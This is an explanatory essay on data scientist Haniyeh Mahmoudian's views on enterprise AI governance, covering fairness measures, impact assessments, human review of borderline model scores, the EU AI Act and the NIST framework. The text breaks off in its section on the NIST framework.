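# Haniyeh Mahmoudian's views on enterprise AI governance and risk management

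## Who Haniyeh Mahmoudian is and what she means by AI governance

Haniyeh Mahmoudian is a data scientist who works on how companies and public agencies should manage artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021 she became the first Global AI Ethicist at DataRobot, a Boston company that sells software for building and running machine-learning models. A year later she joined the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts that advises the US President.

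AI governance means the rules, policies and procedures by which an organisation manages the development, deployment and use of AI. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a model has to decide who approves the model, which tests it must pass, who monitors it once it is running and who is responsible for its mistakes. Mahmoudian's last known public statements on this subject are from 2024.

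### From astrophysics to AI ethics

Mahmoudian studied physics at Sharif University of Technology and earned a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics at the University of Bonn. According to *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, a career profile on The Org, she then worked as a data scientist at ACI Worldwide and at Oracle, where she focused on fairness in machine learning. The profile dates her employment at DataRobot from June 2019 to September 2024. In her earlier jobs there, she worked in research and directly with customers.

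Her best-known technical work there is the platform's code for statistical parity, which VentureBeat (2021) credited her with writing. The technology news site interviewed her after giving her an award for responsibility and ethics in AI. Statistical parity compares how often each group of people gets the favourable outcome. A model that screens job applications fails the test if it passes 25 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women. She also wrote the feature that explains such results in plain language. She told the interviewer that non-technical colleagues could not follow a technical account of a model's behaviour, and that merely telling them their model was biased solved nothing. She intended the explanations to direct them to the data where the problem lay.

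In April 2021 DataRobot (2021) announced her appointment as Global AI Ethicist, leading a new Applied AI Ethics Team that would write guidance for customers and work on governance frameworks. Slides from March of that year already gave her that title. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed her to the NAIAC as one of its 27 first members, for a three-year term renewable once. The members included employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic, as well as academics and people from non-profits. By 2023 she was co-chair of the committee's working group on the future of AI. It is not public whether she is still a member. *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page that the US standards institute NIST updated in July 2026, names no current members and lists no upcoming meetings.

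### An ethicist at a software vendor

DataRobot's platform automates much of a data scientist's work. A customer supplies data, and the software builds competing models, ranks them, puts the chosen one into use and tracks it. In 2021 the company counted a third of the Fortune 50 among its customers, along with large banks, health insurers and US defence, intelligence and civilian agencies. It has since added generative AI and agents, including a set of applications for government that it launched in May 2025 (DataRobot, 2025).

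This position gave Mahmoudian knowledge that an outside critic would find hard to get. She had to turn "fairness" into something a program could compute, then explain the number to a bank or an insurer that wanted to deploy a model. Her employer, DataRobot, also had a stake in her advice, since a company that wants controls at every stage of development has a reason to buy a platform that covers every stage. DataRobot's *Trusted AI 101*, an unsigned company guide, moves from general principles to a list of features the company sells: bias tests, automatically written compliance documents, and approval workflows. In *AI Experience Worldwide*, a post about a company conference, Mahmoudian (2021) recommends built-in guardrails at every stage of development, mentions DataRobot's tools as a way to find bias, and ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration.

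None of that makes the advice wrong, but it is a reason to compare it with the views of people who aren't selling a product. Golnoosh Farnadi, a researcher at the Montreal institute Mila, also holds that bias can enter at any stage of building a model. In Mila's *Making AI fairer*, she warns that repairing the data or the algorithm may still leave harm when an organisation uses the model for high-stakes decisions, a less convenient point for a seller of bias tools. She therefore says a model should assist and never decide unsupervised.

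Mahmoudian speaks for herself in her signed posts, interviews and 2023 testimony to Congress, which she gave as an individual and expressly not on behalf of any organisation. Her quotations in press releases are company statements. For example, DataRobot (2024) quoted her on its "unwavering commitment" to AI safety when it announced that it had joined a government consortium. Posts by her colleagues and unsigned guides show the setting she worked in and perhaps her influence, but they cannot establish what she thinks. The same is true of NAIAC reports, which 27 people had to agree on.

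### Governance over the life of a model

Mahmoudian gave her fullest definition of AI governance in that testimony, to a House subcommittee examining AI on the battlefield. *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist* (Mahmoudian, 2023) defines it as a "system of rules, policies, and procedures" for managing and overseeing the development, deployment and continuing use of AI. The system regulates a lifecycle of data collection and processing, model development, training and testing, deployment, and continuous monitoring. Her advice was for the Department of Defense, but the definition is not specific to the military and fits a company just as well.

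An employer that receives thousands of applications may want a model to choose which CVs a recruiter will read. This use is now common. *Confronting the inherent bias of artificial intelligence* (Shubair, 2025) cites a World Economic Forum figure that 88% of companies use some form of AI in the initial screening of candidates.

An AI project can go wrong before any data is collected. In a slide deck on government data in *Data Ethics*, Kwartler and Mahmoudian (2021) include a step before data collection in which the organisation decides what question the model should answer. (Ted Kwartler was DataRobot's vice president for trusted AI.) An employer, for example, may want to know who will do a job well, but its records may only show whom its recruiters liked. The list in the 2023 testimony omits this step, but Mahmoudian had not dropped the idea. She also discussed what to ask before designing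 a model on the In AI We Trust? podcast episode *Dr. Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot)*.

Shubair recounts that Amazon built a recruiting tool on its past hiring records, and the tool discriminated against women. This happened because the model had correctly learned the pattern in those records.

During development, the team picks the features, or pieces of information, that the model may use. Deleting the gender column helps little if other columns reveal gender, such as a sports club or a gap in employment. Scott Reed, a member of the Applied AI Ethics Team, described checking for this in DataRobot's *Bias in AI* (2021) by building another model that tries to predict the protected trait and treating any features that predict it well as suspect. Another fault is leakage, where a feature contains information that will not exist when the model is in use. If the training records include a salary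 field that staff fill in only after making an offer, the model will perform very well in testing and fail on real applicants.

Testing can miss a high error rate in one group if it measures only overall accuracy. Suppose the screen misjudges 5% of 900 younger applicants and 25% of 100 older ones. That makes 70 errors in 1,000 (45 plus 25), so the report to management gives an accuracy of 93%. The error rate for older applicants is five times as high as for younger ones, but nobody will know unless a rule requires the testers to break the figure down by group.

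At deployment, a model's score becomes a decision. The model rates each applicant between 0 and 1, and a person has to choose the cutoff. Kwartler and Mahmoudian illustrate the effect with two retail firms that apply for a loan. Both have revenue of $5 million; one has 22 employees and has traded for 10 months, and the other has 24 employees and has traded for 13. One scores above the cutoff and the other below it. The same can happen to two nearly identical job applicants, and no one will notice if recruiters never open files below the cutoff. To help the applicant, human oversight, the arrangements that let people review a system's outputs and override or stop it, has to exist at this point.

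After launch, a hiring model that passed its tests in spring may perform poorly by autumn because the job or the application form has changed, or because applicants have started writing their CVs with chatbots. The slides recommend monitoring performance, data integrity and fairness. Even good monitoring can't fully measure the model's performance, because the employer learns how the people it hired turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done.

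Different people are responsible for these faults. Personnel staff hold the records, data scientists choose the features, a manager sets the cutoff, and an IT department runs the resulting system. A rule that binds only the data scientists would miss about half of the faults, which is the best reason for Mahmoudian's broad definition and her insistence on "clear lines of responsibility". She also wants everyone involved to know enough about AI to do their part. Her definition specifies how much of the process governance must cover but not how strict it must be, so a company with a two-page policy that nobody reads could truthfully say it has rules, policies and procedures.

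### Ethics as a matter of the whole process

Two years before the testimony, Mahmoudian had made the same point about ethics. When VentureBeat asked what people overlook in discussions of responsible AI, she said they tie ethics directly to bias and fairness, but "it's about the whole process". She said a company that releases a model that performs badly can hurt the people who rely on it, and that some might consider this unethical.

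She also had a tactical reason. Talk of ethics as fairness can come across as "one group trying to push their ideas onto others", and she wanted to avoid that. An engineer who resents being lectured about bias may still accept that shipping a broken model is wrong.

A simple case supports the argument well. A hiring screen that picked applicants by lottery would satisfy statistical parity almost perfectly, since men and women would pass at the same rate. Anyone who checked only for bias would approve it, even though it would reject most of the qualified applicants.

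But her claim needs two qualifications. First, she was right to hedge it ("some might consider"), because a music service that recommends dull songs performs badly without wronging anybody. Whether a bad model is an ethical failure depends on how much is at stake for the people affected. Second, a model that performs well can still do harm. Kwartler and Mahmoudian note that public data can help identify at-risk populations for aid, but also for surveillance or police action. A model that identifies people more accurately for surveillance or police action is worse for them.

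Such a broad definition also carries a risk she does not address. If ordinary quality control counts as ethics, a company can report its accuracy tests as ethics work and avoid awkward questions about fairness.

### Where ethics sits within trust

DataRobot organises the subject under the heading of trust. *Trusted AI 101* divides trust in an AI system into three categories and the categories into 13 "dimensions":

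| Category | What it asks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the model predict? | Data quality; accuracy; robustness and stability; speed |
| Operations | How reliable is the system the model runs on? | Compliance; security; humility; governance and monitoring; business rules |
| Ethics | Does the model fit our values, and what does it do in the world? | Privacy; bias and fairness; explainability and transparency; impact |

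"Humility" here means that the system detects when a prediction is uncertain and responds, such as by returning an error instead of a score.

The scheme is the company's, and what Mahmoudian has said and written under her own name matches it only in part. In a March 2023 episode of the podcast How AI Happens, *DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D* (2023), she described ethics as "a sub-category" of trust within a system, and said that one cannot truly think about trusting a system without it. That agrees with the guide. But the guide lists governance as one of 13 dimensions, under operations, while her testimony four months later describes it as spanning the entire lifecycle. Her 2021 remark about badly performing models also departs from the scheme, since it treats a failure of performance as a possible failure of ethics.

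The mismatch is probably more in her vocabulary than in her convictions. In both years she wanted the people who check accuracy and the people who check fairness to judge the same system together. On the podcast she talked about guardrails, which data scientists see as good technical practice and which she wanted to extend to governance and ethics. Still, trust is a hard concept to organise around. The guide calls it a characteristic of the relationship between a person and a system, and a recruiter may completely trust a screening system that treats applicants badly. The guide's "impact" dimension does cover the individuals affected by a model's decisions, but their protection depends on how seriously a company takes that one item.

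### The charge that "responsible AI" is a buzzword

VentureBeat also asked whether talk of responsible AI was becoming a façade. "To be honest, it is used as a buzzword in industry," Mahmoudian replied. But she gave companies the benefit of the doubt, arguing that they were starting to mean it because it was in their interest. Surveys showed that they feared losing customers over AI bias, and one bad headline could jeopardize a brand.

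Her employer, DataRobot, ran some surveys of the kind she had in mind. DataRobot (2019) questioned more than 350 managers in the US and the UK who were involved in buying AI, and found that they worried most about damage to the brand and loss of customer trust. In a second survey, in December 2021, after her interview, loss of customer trust again came first among the feared consequences of bias, at 56%, and about three quarters of the organisations had plans to detect bias (BigDATAwire, 2022). These results are decent evidence that organisations do fear the consequences of bias and that this fear prompts at least some activity.

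In the same survey, 36% of organisations reported that they had suffered from AI bias, and the consequences they described support only half of her account (DataRobot, 2022). Of these organisations, 62% had lost revenue and 61% had lost customers, but only 6% had faced reputational damage or a media backlash, the bad headline she described. Legal costs had affected 35%, although lawsuits ranked sixth among the seven consequences managers feared, which suggests that managers were worried about the wrong risk. All these figures are managers' own reports to a company that sells bias detection, and a manager can rarely know that a customer left because of a biased model.

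A larger difficulty is that the motive protects customers, and the customer for a hiring screen is the employer. A rejected applicant buys nothing from the vendor and often nothing from the employer, seldom learns that a model was involved, and cannot compare her result with anyone else's, so neither company loses revenue when the screen wrongs her. Publicity can give applicants some protection, since Amazon's tool did embarrass Amazon, but someone has to find the fault and a newspaper has to report it, and the 6% figure suggests that this seldom happens.

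Some of DataRobot's own clients lack this motive. An intelligence service has no customers who might leave, and a person who depends on a public benefit cannot take their claim to a rival agency. If a model misjudges such people, an organisation's fear for its brand will do little to protect them. They need a law, or an internal rule that forces the organisation to consider them before it builds anything. The impact assessments that Mahmoudian was recommending in the same period are an internal rule of this kind.

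## How a company should assess, document and oversee a model: her work in 2020 and 2021

An impact assessment is a structured record of who a system will affect, what could go wrong and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation starts the assessment before it builds the system. Mahmoudian's team wrote one for a US government forecasting project during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in late 2021 DataRobot published several posts on how other organisations could write their own.

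Those posts appeared under her colleagues' names. Scott Reed worked on the team she led, and Ted Kwartler, who presented the March 2021 slides with her, told VentureBeat that he helped lead a team working on applied AI ethics. Their accounts are therefore probably close to her own practice. The post by Colin Priest, the company's vice president for AI strategy, is weaker evidence of her views. In her own interviews and slides from 2021, she was most specific about how to choose a measure of fairness and gave general advice on the rest. She told VentureBeat that a company should understand its own process, adopt a framework, and pick the parts of it that suit its industry and projects.

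### The steps of an assessment

The loan model in Kwartler and Mahmoudian's slides illustrates what an assessment involves. It selects small businesses for government-backed loans based on their revenue, industry, number of employees and time in business.

In DataRobot's *How to Build & Govern Trusted AI Systems* (2021), Kwartler writes that the company begins some of its most sensitive projects with an impact assessment to find out who has a stake. For the loan model, the obvious stakeholders are the lender's managers, its loan officers and the applicants. DataRobot's unsigned guide *Impact as a Dimension of Trusted AI* adds lawyers and security staff, and advises companies to ask whether the model might affect some communities differently from others. A lender that took this advice would also think about firms in towns where it has made few loans, because the model's training data will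 include little about them.

Next, the company ranks the risk of the decision. In DataRobot's post on process, Reed recommends using a risk matrix to decide how much the model may do alone and where a person should step in. Refusing a healthy firm is a serious and fairly likely error, so the loan model would rank high. To save labour, Priest suggests in DataRobot's *An Introduction to AI Impact Statements* (2021) that a company list all its planned and running models, give each a risk score with a short form, and have a team from several departments write a detailed assessment of one high-risk model. He notes that an app that recommends music needs less scrutiny than AI used for recruitment or medical diagnosis.

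This is sensible, but it makes the short form very important. The person who fills it in will usually want the project to go ahead, and a low score ends the scrutiny. Someone outside the project should at least check a sample of the low scores.

Reed wants the assessment of a high-risk model to cover the stakeholders' views, where the data came from, how the model was built, bias and fairness, and deployment. He does not give a template, but the record for the loan model might contain the following.

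| Part of the record | What the lender would write down |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | Where the old loan files came from, which years they cover, and which firms have no repayment record because the lender refused them |
| Model building | Which features the team used, which it rejected and why, and how it tested the result |
| Bias and fairness | Which groups the team compared, which measure it chose, who chose it, and the figures |
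| Deployment | The cutoff, who monitors the model, and who can override a decision |

A record like this is the core of model documentation, the written account of a model's purpose, data, tests, limits and changes. It lets someone who did not build the model check it. For example, without the entry about refused firms, a newcomer who saw only the accuracy figure would not know that the model had learned nothing about how those firms would have repaid.

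DataRobot recommends making the first assessment before modelling starts, while the team is still evaluating its data sources, and returning to it when the team evaluates the model, when the model goes into production, and while it runs. Returning to it matters because an assessment made before modelling can contain only plans, so a company that never updates it has documented only what it meant to do. DataRobot also wants the assessment to cover whether people learn that an AI system is in use and whether they can question its decision, which may be the most valuable part for a refused applicant.

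The main argument for such assessments is that changing the question a model should answer takes a meeting or two before a team builds it, but may mean rebuilding the model after launch. But none of the DataRobot posts describes a project that an assessment altered or stopped. Kwartler told VentureBeat in June 2021 that organisations were willing to write impact assessments and pay for outside audits, which is little evidence that they were willing to act on the findings. Priest also presents the impact statement as a test of business value, and ends by offering a workshop to find a customer's best uses for AI. A manager who needs the same document to win approval for a project has a reason to play down the project's risks.

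A company could check whether its assessments affect its decisions by counting how many of last year's led it to change the data, move a cutoff or drop a project. If none out of forty did, the assessments are probably only a formality.

### The COVID-19 impact statement

The best-known assessment by Mahmoudian's team was of a pandemic simulation. According to VentureBeat, the US government used her research on modelling levels of risk to improve its COVID-19 forecasts, and Moderna used it for vaccine trials. Eric Hargan, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, called her work "instrumental in assuring that the simulation was unbiased and fair in its predictions". He also said that the team's impact statement "broke new ground in AI public policy" and was being considered as a model for legislation.

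The statement does not appear to be public, and published accounts of the project do not list its contents, but they do show what it should have covered. Healthcare Digital's *DataRobot*, an interview with the company's vice president for public health, Sally Embrey, describes what is probably the same work. A vaccine trial compares infections among people given the vaccine and people given a placebo, so it needs participants in places where the virus is about to spread. A trial site opened after a surge had begun would not be ready until the surge had passed. DataRobot therefore forecast surges eight to twelve weeks ahead. Early volunteers had been mostly white health workers, and the forecasts also helped recruiters find areas with large minority populations.

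An unfair forecast could have done harm here. If a poor county tests few people, its recorded cases stay low, so the model may miss a surge there and the trial would recruit elsewhere. In DataRobot's *Five Ways AI Can Help States Solve Their Hardest Problems* (2021), Sara Marshall, who handled the company's business with state governments, describes a related problem in Houston in 2020, when a backlog of late reports looked like a coming wave of infections. She writes that DataRobot's system corrected for backlogs and identified small counties with high infection rates as well as big cities. The data section of an impact statement should cover these issues, and this one may have covered them.

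Hargan's praise is not an evaluation, because it includes no figures and Hargan was a senior official of a department that had worked with DataRobot on the trials. Marshall reports an error that was, on average, 21% lower than that of all other published competing models over six to eight weeks. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and an average doesn't show how much the error varied. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022) compared short-term forecasts of reported deaths over the first year and a half of the US pandemic. Accuracy varied greatly between models and within single models, while a combination of all eligible models was more consistent.

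To show that a forecast was fair, DataRobot would have had to publish the forecast's errors separately for, say, counties with large and small minority populations. A company could publish something about fairness, as Google did with a case study of the ethics review of its own COVID-19 forecasts. Google undertook that review because of the pandemic's heavier toll on racial and ethnic minorities.

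### Who should take part

Kwartler's post on people divides those who must work together on a model into four roles. "Innovators" are the business leaders who find a problem and frame it for machine learning. "Creators" are the data scientists and other technical staff who collect the data and build the model. "Implementers" are the IT staff who take over the model and have to keep it stable and secure. "Consumers" use the model's output or are affected by it.

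Each of them knows something the others don't. At the lender, the head of small-business lending knows what the loans are for, the data scientist knows the model performs poorly on new firms, and the IT engineer knows one data feed arrives a week late. A loan officer may know that staff in one branch guess the number of employees when an applicant leaves the box empty. Kwartler made a similar point to VentureBeat when he said that data scientists sent to sit with call-centre agents would find faults in the data by watching people produce it. He also thinks companies must educate participants before they can contribute, since many lack the basic knowledge of data the discussion requires.

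Mahmoudian made the case herself in May 2023 on *Dr. Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot): Who should be involved in AI ethics?*, a podcast episode from EqualAI, a non-profit that works against bias in AI. She stressed the importance of involving multiple stakeholders in the design of a system and described culture as a key element of responsible development. On How AI Happens in March 2023, she had applied a similar idea to software, saying that the features a system needs depend on who is using it. She therefore shares Kwartler's interest in different roles, though the fourfold scheme is his.

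The scheme's last role, the consumer, is a weak spot. Kwartler includes in it both a company's compliance team and the individual who has to make sense of a decision about her. The compliance team has a budget and access to the model, while a refused applicant has neither and won't be invited to the meeting unless the company makes a point of it. A lender could ask a local business association to comment on the plan, or interview a few firms it turned down last year. Otherwise, everyone at the meeting will work for the lender, even if they come from different departments.

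### Choosing the measure of fairness

Kwartler and Mahmoudian asked their audience whether a model should be fair by representation or by error rate. Fairness by representation means that each group receives favourable outcomes at the same rate, which is what Mahmoudian's statistical parity code checks. Fairness by error rate means that the model is wrong equally often for each group. Mahmoudian told VentureBeat that the choice depends on how the model is used. In hiring, she said, a company would probably want equal representation because it wants a diverse workforce. In health care, it would probably care more about "making sure the model isn't wrongfully denying access for the patients".

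The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a hiring screen passes 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% that US regulators have long used as a rule of thumb, so the screen fails on representation. Now suppose that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and that everyone the screen passes is among them. The screen wrongly rejects 10 of the 50 qualified men and 6 of the 30 qualified women, or 20% of each group, so it is fair when judged by wrongful rejections.

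The verdict depends on the figure of 30 qualified women, which an employer would normally get from its own past records. If those records underrate women and 45 were really qualified, the screen turned away 21 of them, almost half. The best argument for Mahmoudian's choice in hiring is that comparing selection rates does not depend on the employer's past opinion of who was good. The disadvantage of this comparison is that two groups of applicants may really differ, for example in how many hold a required licence. In DataRobot's post on bias, Reed mentions a compromise, comparing men and women with the same number of years of experience. That helps, but it treats experience as a neutral measure, which people who have taken years off to raise children might dispute.

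In health care, a numerical example supports her other choice. If two groups of 1,000 patients apply for a care programme, and 200 patients in group A and 400 in group B are eligible, a model that approves 200 people in each group achieves equal representation. But it denies care to at least half of the eligible patients in group B, while it may approve every eligible patient in group A. A model that made no mistakes would approve 20% of group A and 40% of group B, so it would not achieve equal representation. Reed writes that a company generally cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness at once and has to decide which comes first, with help from its legal or compliance staff and an analysis of the consequences for the people affected.

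Even in health care, counting wrongful denials works only if the records correctly show who is eligible. Priest mentions systems that prioritized hospital patients who spent more money over those with chronic illness. If a hospital treats spending as a sign of need, passing over a sick patient who could not afford treatment does not show up as an error.

Some researchers object to relying on such measures at all. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Sharad Goel finds serious statistical limits in three popular definitions of fairness, including the one that requires equal error rates. For example, a group's error rate depends on how many of its members are borderline cases, so a lender that treats all applicants with the same risk alike may still make more mistakes about one group than another. Mahmoudian's advice to choose the measure by its use still holds, but a company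 should treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness.

US employers are under less federal pressure to compare selection rates than they were in 2021, so more depends on whether a company decides to do so itself. Under disparate-impact liability, an employer may have to answer for a practice that disadvantages one group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, recounts that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to repeal their regulations on this liability, and that the Justice Department did so. The Leadership Conference, which campaigns for disparate-impact liability, argues that it gives developers their incentive to test for discriminatory results.

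### Human review near the cutoff

Kwartler and Mahmoudian say that a model, unlike a calculator, which is always correct, will be wrong from the moment someone builds it. In their loan example, a lender gives out too much credit if it sets the cutoff too low and misses good borrowers if it sets it too high. Kwartler's solution, which he explained to VentureBeat, is to have a person review the cases whose scores fall within a band around the cutoff. This is one form of the "humility" in DataRobot's trust scheme.

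Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications in a month and 8% of them, or 800, score close to the cutoff. At 15 minutes each, reviewing those 800 would take 200 hours, somewhat more than one full-time employee can work in a month. Reviewing every application would take 2,500 hours. Limiting review to this band makes human oversight practical and directs it to the cases where the model is least certain.

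But no person reviews the other 9,200 applicants. If the model is wrong about 30% of the borderline cases and 5% of the rest, it makes 240 errors inside the band and 460 outside it. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only about a third of the total. The confident errors may also be more unfair, for instance if the model gives very low scores to sound firms whose owners recently arrived in the country. The lender could catch some of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of clear refusals. Reviewing 200 of them would take another 50 hours.

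When DataRobot introduced humility rules in *The Feedback Loop* (2020), customers could use them to replace an uncertain prediction with a "safe" one, override extreme values or withhold the prediction. In the company's manual, *Set up humility rules*, the ready-made rule for uncertain predictions has the action "No operation". A lender that accepts this default gets a system that detects borderline cases but doesn't change their scores. The lender still has to hire someone to review these cases and give that person the authority to change the outcome.

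Some uses call for a person to be involved in every case. At a DataRobot session that Cloud Wars covered, the presenters described a children's hospital that sends predictions of malnutrition to the child's paediatrician, who makes the decision. The paediatrician can examine the child and so has information the model lacks. A loan reviewer who sees only the four facts the model used is in a much weaker position.

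Kwartler's scheme needs reviewers who know when to distrust the model, and research gives further reason for caution about whether they will. Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people used a risk score to help them make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial. The participants could not judge well how accurate the score or their own predictions were. They did not rely on the score more when it was better, and they showed bias in how they responded to it. They were lay people, and an experienced loan officer may do better.

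A lender can reduce the danger by having reviewers write down their own view before they see the score. It should also track how often they disagree with the model. The lender sent them the 800 borderline cases because the model was unsure, so if they overturn only 8, they are probably just approving what the model suggests.

### Who can refuse a launch

Reed writes that an impact assessment should let stakeholders maintain control and have a failsafe way to override the system. Overriding one decision is different from keeping a model out of use, however, and neither Reed nor Kwartler names anyone who can refuse a launch. It is also unclear from Mahmoudian's interview and slides from 2021 who has that power.

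The loan model might wrongly refuse 12% of healthy firms in one group and 25% in another. The compliance officer might then object to launching it, even though the IT department is ready and the head of lending has promised the board a launch in March. The lender has followed every step so far: it has identified the stakeholders, documented the data, run the bias tests and brought all the departments together. If the head of lending makes the final decision, the lender will record the objection in the assessment and launch the model anyway. The culture that Mahmoudian described on the EqualAI podcast may make it easier for the compliance officer to object, but it does not require anyone to act on the objection.

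One argument against giving the compliance officer a veto is that people who take the blame for bad launches and get no credit for good ones tend to refuse too much. Delays also hurt the firms that a better model would have approved. A reasonable arrangement would limit the veto to high-risk uses and let a named executive overrule it in writing. DataRobot sells approval workflows that could enforce such a rule, but the customer has to decide whose approval counts.

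Kwartler told VentureBeat that many of the processes for managing model risk already existed, though not yet for AI. But his scheme places the model risk team among the consumers, who receive a model's output after others have built and installed it. If a company wanted this team to be able to stop a launch, it would have to involve the team before the IT department takes over the model, and state in writing that the team can refuse it.

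## Regulation and standards: her comments from the 2021 EU draft to the NIST framework

When a company decides which of its own models are high-risk, the people who want a project to go ahead can give it a low score. A law can make that decision instead. In April 2021, a draft of such a law leaked from the European Union, and the technology site ZDNET asked Mahmoudian what it meant for the United States.

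Nichols (2021), in *Leaked AI regulation*, reports that Mahmoudian welcomed the EU draft for clearing up "some ambiguity". Without legislation, companies had been unsure which uses counted as high-risk, which to her meant uses that affect individuals' lives. She thought a defined list would be valuable in the US too, and approved of the plan to revise it as the technology changed. She called the audit requirement "unexpected but not surprising", and added that DataRobot already assessed the risks and impact of its own projects. Self-assessment is a weaker safeguard than an outside audit because the company has an interest in the result.

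She also said that some people might find the rules too prescriptive and that some requirements might hinder small businesses and start-ups. The interview appeared on 26 April, five days after the official proposal, which Kahn (2021) covered for Fortune in *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation likely to have an impact*. But the questions were about the leaked draft, so her answers are a first reaction to an early text.

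### The argument from scale

Her main reason for wanting some regulation was the number of people an AI system can affect. She told ZDNET that a biased hiring system can do far more harm than a biased hiring manager, whose harm is limited because it involves "a single person and a single company".

Suppose a biased manager considers 200 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 10 of them. If 500 employers each use the same biased screen on 2,000 applicants, and it errs at the same rate, it wrongly rejects 50,000.

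A shared system also removes a rejected applicant's chance of being accepted by another employer that uses it. If ten employers judge independently and each has a 30% chance of rejecting a qualified person, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cutoff, that chance is 30%. Mahmoudian did not make this point, but it strengthens her case.

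Scale also has an advantage, because an auditor can run test applications through one system and one correction then reaches all 500 employers, which would be impossible with 500 managers. The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the EU's law, argues that well-designed systems can reduce bias in recruitment. Her argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer human managers, but it does support inspecting a widely used system before its release and placing the strictest duties on the vendor.

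### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The duties it imposes depend on the risk of a system's intended purpose, so the same text-ranking model can be minimal-risk when it sorts customer complaints and high-risk when it sorts CVs.

| Level of risk | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons | A ban |
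| High | Filtering job applications; assessing a person's creditworthiness | Duties for both the provider and the user |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | A duty to disclose that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Most AI systems | No additional duties |

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

For high-risk systems, the Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must also register the system in a public database and remains responsible for it throughout its life. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to someone with the means to carry it out. An employer must also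 tell its workers when it uses such a system on them, and job applicants must be told when one helps make decisions about them.

This is close to Mahmoudian's idea of governance, since it covers the whole lifecycle and defines who is responsible for what. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also thought it made sense to have different rules for different levels of risk, but found that some provisions of the draft had surprising legal implications.

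The Act has gaps that affect her examples. Some deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it: public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens CVs has no such duty. The entry on credit covers only natural persons, so a model that scores incorporated small businesses, like the one in her 2021 slides, is probably not covered. A company that relied only on the Act's list would skip an impact assessment in both cases.

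### Her hopes and worries compared with the law in late 2026

Mahmoudian got the evolving list she wanted. It names uses in eight areas, and the Commission reviews it every year and can amend it. A company can use the list to check whether it has duties, but it also needs to know how to fulfil them. For example, the Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, but a vendor has to guess whether 100 older applicants among 1,000 are enough.

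Technical standards should answer such questions. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but the two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission calls the standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", and it proposed a postponement because they were late.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the regulation's adoption, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring screens, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Employers will therefore have waited more than six and a half years from Mahmoudian's interview for the clarity she praised.

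To meet the audit duty, the provider of a hiring screen carries out its own assessment, and only some kinds of system need one from an independent body. So for most vendors, the internal assessments that Mahmoudian mentioned to ZDNET are fair preparation for the law. Applicants get less protection than they would from an outside inspection.

Her worry about small firms has been influential. Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update* reported that the Council of the EU, when negotiating the postponement, sought to extend existing relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The worry is reasonable as far as costs go. If documenting and testing a system costs €100,000, a vendor with annual revenue of €50 million spends 0.2% of it, while one with €500,000 spends 20%.

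But exempting small companies conflicts with her argument about scale. A start-up with ten employees can screen a million CVs, and a wrongly rejected applicant is harmed just as much when the vendor is small. Helping small companies comply would fit her position better. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a system under a regulator's supervision, but the 2026 amendment also gave national authorities until August 2027 to set them up.

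Mahmoudian discussed the Act again on a podcast hosted by Sanjay Puri, in an undated episode that also covered President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The notes to the episode, Regulating AI's *Educating Society on Responsible Use of AI with Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, list the need for "flexible and adaptable legislative frameworks", accountability at every stage, and disclosure to an AI system's users. The wording is the host's, so it shows her themes but not her exact position.

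Flexibility is harder to combine with clarity than those notes suggest. A vendor that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money early, while a competitor that did nothing got 16 more months to comply. If that happens often, companies will learn to wait. A legislature can discourage this by keeping its deadlines fixed and regularly revising only the list of uses.

In an unsigned statement of March 2024, her employer, DataRobot (2024), said it was "proud to support the EU AI Act" and then promoted its governance software. Her own published comments are more cautious.

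### The four functions of the NIST framework

In January 2023 the US standards institute published the NIST AI RMF, a voluntary framework that any organisation can use to manage the risks of AI. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

One military use that Mahmoudian described to Congress is tracking soldiers' fatigue and predicting injuries with wearable sensors. A warehouse company could do the same with its workers.

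The company governs by setting policies and assigning responsibility. It might forbid managers from using fatigue scores in dismissal decisions and name the executive who is accountable for the system. This function applies across all the others.

In the NIST framework's "map" function, an organization works out the system's context: what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. For example, workers might hide an injury if they expect to lose shifts over a bad score. An impact assessment would contain much of this information.

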